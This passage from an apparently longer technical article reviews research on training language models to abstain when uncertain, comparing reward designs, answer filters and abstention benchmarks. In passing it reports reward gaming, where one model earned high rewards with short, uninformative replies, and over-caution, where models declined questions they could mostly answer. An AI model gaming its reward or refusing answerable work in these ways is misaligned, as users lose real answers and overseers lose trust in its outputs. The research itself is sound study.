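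The comparison with supervised labels is not entirely fair. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the target only if all 256 were wrong. If even one was right, the target was still the correct answer, whereas the reward favors answering only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Labels with a 50% cut-off might have closed part of the gap.

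The researchers also tried other rewards for abstaining, this time with documents supplied. If abstaining earns a, and right and wrong answers still earn +1 and −1, the threshold becomes (1 + a)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

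The model became more cautious as the threshold rose, as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of zero for abstaining because it gives the best balance, but their main measure, right answers minus wrong ones, also counts abstaining as zero. If abstaining were worth half a point in the final score, the version trained with +0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

Chen and colleagues used a different reward, called binary retrieval-augmented reward. The model responds to real users' requests, a program finds relevant web pages, and a larger model checks the whole response against them. The reward is 1 if nothing in the response contradicts the pages and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a right answer. With this reward alone, a model could maximize its expected reward by abstaining whenever it was uncertain.

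A penalty for drifting from the original model prevents this. The original model usually answered, so the way to raise the reward with the smallest penalty is to keep the answers that tend to be right and replace the ones that tend to be wrong. When Chen and colleagues made the penalty too weak in one test, the model earned high rewards with very short, uninformative responses.

With Qwen3-8B, wrong answers on PopQA fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. This is a drop of 44.4 percentage points, or 62% of the errors, though the paper's abstract describes it as 44.4% fewer wrong answers. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions and got about 18% right, down from about 20% before training. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%.

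The method also made biographies more selective. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had therefore learned to leave out doubtful details as well as to decline whole questions.

### Leaving the model alone and filtering its answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate program to decide which of its answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, from October 2026, compares this approach with reinforcement learning. Both methods used Qwen3-14B and short trivia questions. A right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one scored −τ and abstaining scored 0, so answering was better than abstaining on average only when the chance of being right was above τ. The researchers trained with τ set to 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and tested with 0.65 and 0.85.

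The simplest filter prompts the original model to judge whether its answer is true and takes the difference between the scores of "True" and "False". A formula fitted to the model's answers to 500 questions not used in the test converts this difference into a probability that the answer is right, and the filter shows the answer if that probability exceeds τ. The trained selector works the same way but uses a copy of the model that the researchers fine-tuned to judge answers, using 8,000 of the original model's answers to 2,000 questions.

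| Method on TriviaQA | Questions answered (%) | Share of answers that were wrong (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4 | 42.9 | −0.141 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning versions | 27.6 | 22.1 | 0.009 |
| Simple filter | 20.2 | 23.0 | 0.024 |
| Trained selector | 30.9 | 14.5 | 0.042 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | – | 0 |

The simple filter, which needed no model training, scored higher than every reinforcement-learning version, although the researchers did not test whether that difference was due to chance. The selector's advantage over the filter was statistically significant. It came partly from the higher threshold, where the filter showed only two answers across 2,000 questions.

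The selector also took less time to train. Its three training runs took 1.9 hours in total, plus 1.8 hours to prepare the data, while twelve runs of reinforcement learning took 23.7 hours. But the selector learned from 2,000 questions and reinforcement learning from only 504, with rewards based on exact wording. The results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point. They therefore show only that a small amount of reinforcement learning may help less than a good filter, not that reinforcement learning is the weaker method in general.

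On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector averaged −0.012, and no method beat a program that always abstained.

Freezing the model keeps labels from going out of date in a different way from reinforcement learning. The selector's labels describe the original model, so they stay accurate while that model is frozen. However, this approach adds a step every time someone asks a question, and the developer has to make new labels whenever the model is updated.

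### A model that never abstains

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model produces. If a model says "I don't know" once in 1,000 replies, a group of eight replies will include an abstention 0.8% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 15.4% of the CRAG questions before TruthRL training. If that rate were the same for every question, 74% of groups of eight would include an abstention.

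*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* shows that the penalty has no effect in a group without abstentions. When all eight replies are answers, raising τ lowers every score by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels the change. Right answers still score one point more than wrong ones, so the model learns the same thing as it would from a reward that encourages guessing.

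The usual remedy is to make abstention more common before the rewards begin. The developer can invite the model to say "I don't know" in the prompt, or first fine-tune it on examples of abstention. Those examples are fixed targets, but they don't have to match exactly the questions the model can't answer. They only have to make abstention common enough to appear in the samples, and the rewards can then correct the errors. Chen and colleagues relied on abilities that Qwen3-8B already had from earlier training. It abstained on about 8% of PopQA questions at the start, which was evidently enough.

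*Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, by the blogger kalomaze, describes a small, informal experiment meant for models that almost never abstain. It used questions about invented researchers and about famous ones, who were chosen by how often people view their Wikipedia pages. Qwen3-8B answered each question twice, once normally and once after a hidden note that led it to deny knowing the name. Kalomaze marked the denials as better for invented people and the normal answers as better for famous people.

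After removing the notes, kalomaze trained a single extra layer on top of the frozen model to score the better replies higher, then used this score as the reward. Because the score varies continuously, a slightly more doubtful reply can get a higher reward than a confident one even if none of the replies abstains outright.

In an early run, the model began to deny knowing real people. The two sets of questions were unequal in size, and nothing limited how far the model could push the score. kalomaze then balanced the sets and rewarded replies for matching, not exceeding, the usual scores of the better examples. According to the post, the resulting run of about 300 steps succeeded on new questions.

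This is one person's demonstration on one small model. kalomaze decided in advance that Qwen would know the famous researchers and not the invented ones, so the rewards don't depend on what the model knows. Because these are the easiest cases to predict, written labels would also have been nearly always right.

### Grading errors and excessive caution

The threshold applies to the success rate the grader measures, which may be lower than the true one. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, but a strict grader rejects a third of its right answers because they use different wording. The measured rate is about 47%, so with a penalty of 1 the model learns to abstain on questions it usually gets right.

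Something like this may have happened when Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with simple rules. The published scores imply that the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. Exact matching may also have weakened the reinforcement learning in the October 2026 comparison. Its researchers reviewed 150 responses and found 40 correct answers that exact matching had marked wrong. They had selected the responses by automatic grade and filter decision, so the count doesn't show how common such errors were overall.

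A low threshold doesn't always prevent excessive caution either. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above 10%. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B's right answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2% and its wrong ones fell from 65.9% to 18.8%. On the harder SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, but right ones also fell by about three quarters, from 2.7% to 0.7%.

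In another of the researchers' models, wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, while right answers increased mainly afterward. Declining to answer is one behavior that works for many questions, whereas recalling a fact helps with only one. A developer who stops training early may therefore end up with a more cautious model but miss the gains in accuracy.

### Does the behavior transfer?

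A developer can't train a model on every fact, so the model has to apply what it learns to new questions. Models trained with TruthRL did this fairly well. After training only on CRAG, Llama 3.1 8B answered 30.9% of Natural Questions wrongly from memory, down from 49.2%, and still answered about 44% correctly. On school mathematics, a version trained with reinforcement learning got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%. The version fine-tuned on "I don't know" labels abstained on 91.3% of the same problems, although the original model could solve most of them. This comparison is better evidence for reinforcement learning than the CRAG scores, because it suggests that the supervised model abstained indiscriminately when the kind of question changed.

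Wang and colleagues found that their model learned to abstain only when the prompt told it to. In one experiment, half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When they removed this instruction from all the test prompts, the model never declined an unanswerable question.

The October 2026 models also adjusted little to the threshold in the prompt. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of trivia questions answered fell by only 2.0 percentage points for the version trained with matching penalties, and by 2.2 points for a version trained with the same penalty throughout. If this is typical, tests that state the threshold in their instructions, as Kalai and colleagues propose, will measure an ability that this kind of training doesn't yet provide.

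### Reasoning training and abstention

Much current reinforcement learning rewards only correct solutions to mathematics and coding problems. By the threshold rule, a model with this reward should always attempt an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such training makes models less willing to abstain on other questions. It combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer, such as those with false premises, missing details or no known answer.

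Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants from which developers had built them, even on mathematics and science questions. Letting the models reason for longer raised their accuracy on solvable problems but generally made them abstain less. Their reasoning often included expressions of doubt but still ended in a definite answer.

This comparison is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it looks, because neither reasoning model received direct rewards in that stage. Both models, a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained and a model called s1.1, learned by imitating other models' written reasoning. Tülu 3 is a better test because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then declined after the stage that rewarded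 verifiably correct answers.

Later experiments suggest that the main problem is the reward, not reasoning itself. In Wang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-4B declined only 5.5% of the unanswerable mathematics problems before further training, and 78.1% after training with the small reward for declining. Qwen3-8B, which Chen and colleagues trained, is also a reasoning model. AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and most of its questions have no answer for any model, so it provides little evidence about the limits of a model's memory.

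### Fresh answers or reinforcement learning?

The advantage of reinforcement learning may come mainly from on-policy data, which the model generates in its current state. A developer could get such data by repeatedly testing the model and training it on suitable answers. Wei and colleagues tried something similar with DPO, the preference loss that PretrainRL also uses. They compared a single round of DPO, several rounds with new data each time, and GRPO, which generates new answers throughout training. The table shows the results on CRAG with documents supplied.

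| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong answers (%) | Right minus wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 5.3 |
| DPO on one fixed set of pairs | 43.7 | 6.8 |
| Repeated DPO, round 1 | 40.9 | 12.9 |
| Repeated DPO, round 2 | 39.8 | 16.3 |
| Repeated DPO, round 3 | 29.5 | 28.0 |
| Repeated DPO, round 4 | 33.9 | 19.0 |
| GRPO | 19.4 | 37.2 |

Refreshing the data achieved most of the improvement by the third round, so a large part of the benefit doesn't require full reinforcement learning. The fourth round undid some of that improvement, which the researchers attribute to the limits of repeated training on fixed batches. They didn't try repeating the supervised method with new "I don't know" labels after every round, so it's unclear how close that would come to the same improvement.

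Another test supports the idea that outdated labels are harmful. The researchers added labels from their initial 256 samples to the TruthRL reward, so that abstaining earned +1 on any question the model had always failed. This lowered the score from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the labels became outdated as the model's knowledge changed during training. The score may instead have fallen because the extra reward for abstaining made the model too cautious, but its wrong answers rose slightly, from 19.4% to 21.9%, which fits the first explanation better.

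### Could the loop run throughout pretraining?

The threshold rule doesn't require the model to have finished learning. A developer could pause pretraining at intervals, ask the model questions about the documents it has processed, reward its replies and then resume. The rewards would adjust to what the model knew at each pause, which written targets can't do.

But starting early creates its own exploration problem. A new model gets almost every question wrong, so it soon learns that abstaining always earns more reward than answering. Once it abstains 999 times in 1,000, its samples rarely include an answer, so training can rarely reward it for facts it has learned since. The developer could keep some prompts that require a guess, but would then have to teach the model when to answer ordinary questions with the same confidence.

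The amount of computation required is a larger obstacle. Pretraining processes a document once and gets a target for every token. In the October 2026 experiments, the model generated 24 short replies to each question, and a run took about 14 seconds per question on a single NVIDIA GB10, a chip for desktop machines. At that rate, a million questions would take about 163 days. Data centers are far faster, but they would also have to process far more questions, each with a reliable answer. Checking long responses adds work, and Chen and colleagues found retrieval and verification could easily become the slowest part of training. It takes much less computation to wait until the model's knowledge has settled and then teach it to abstain with a few thousand questions.

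Researchers have nevertheless begun to use rewards in pretraining for other purposes. PretrainRL uses them to teach facts. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) has a model reason before it predicts the next token and rewards it when the prediction matches the text. The model gets no credit for abstaining, so guessing Marwood's birthday is always worthwhile.

*RLP* (2025) also has the model reason first, but the reward is the change in the log of the probability the model gives to the next token. If reasoning raises the probability of "23" from 0.02 to 0.2, the reward is 2.3, and if it lowers the probability to 0.002, the reward is −2.3. Reasoning that leads to a confident wrong date therefore gets a negative reward. This encourages sensible probabilities, but the model still has to predict the date, so it doesn't learn to say that it lacks the fact.

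*Self-Improving Pretraining* (2026) comes closest to what training a model to abstain would require. A stronger, fully trained model compares continuations of a document, including some written by the model in training, on quality, safety and factual accuracy. A continuation that leaves out Marwood's birthday could score higher than one that invents it. But the method is designed to improve text in general, and none of these three methods explicitly rewards the model for saying "I don't know" when it lacks a fact.
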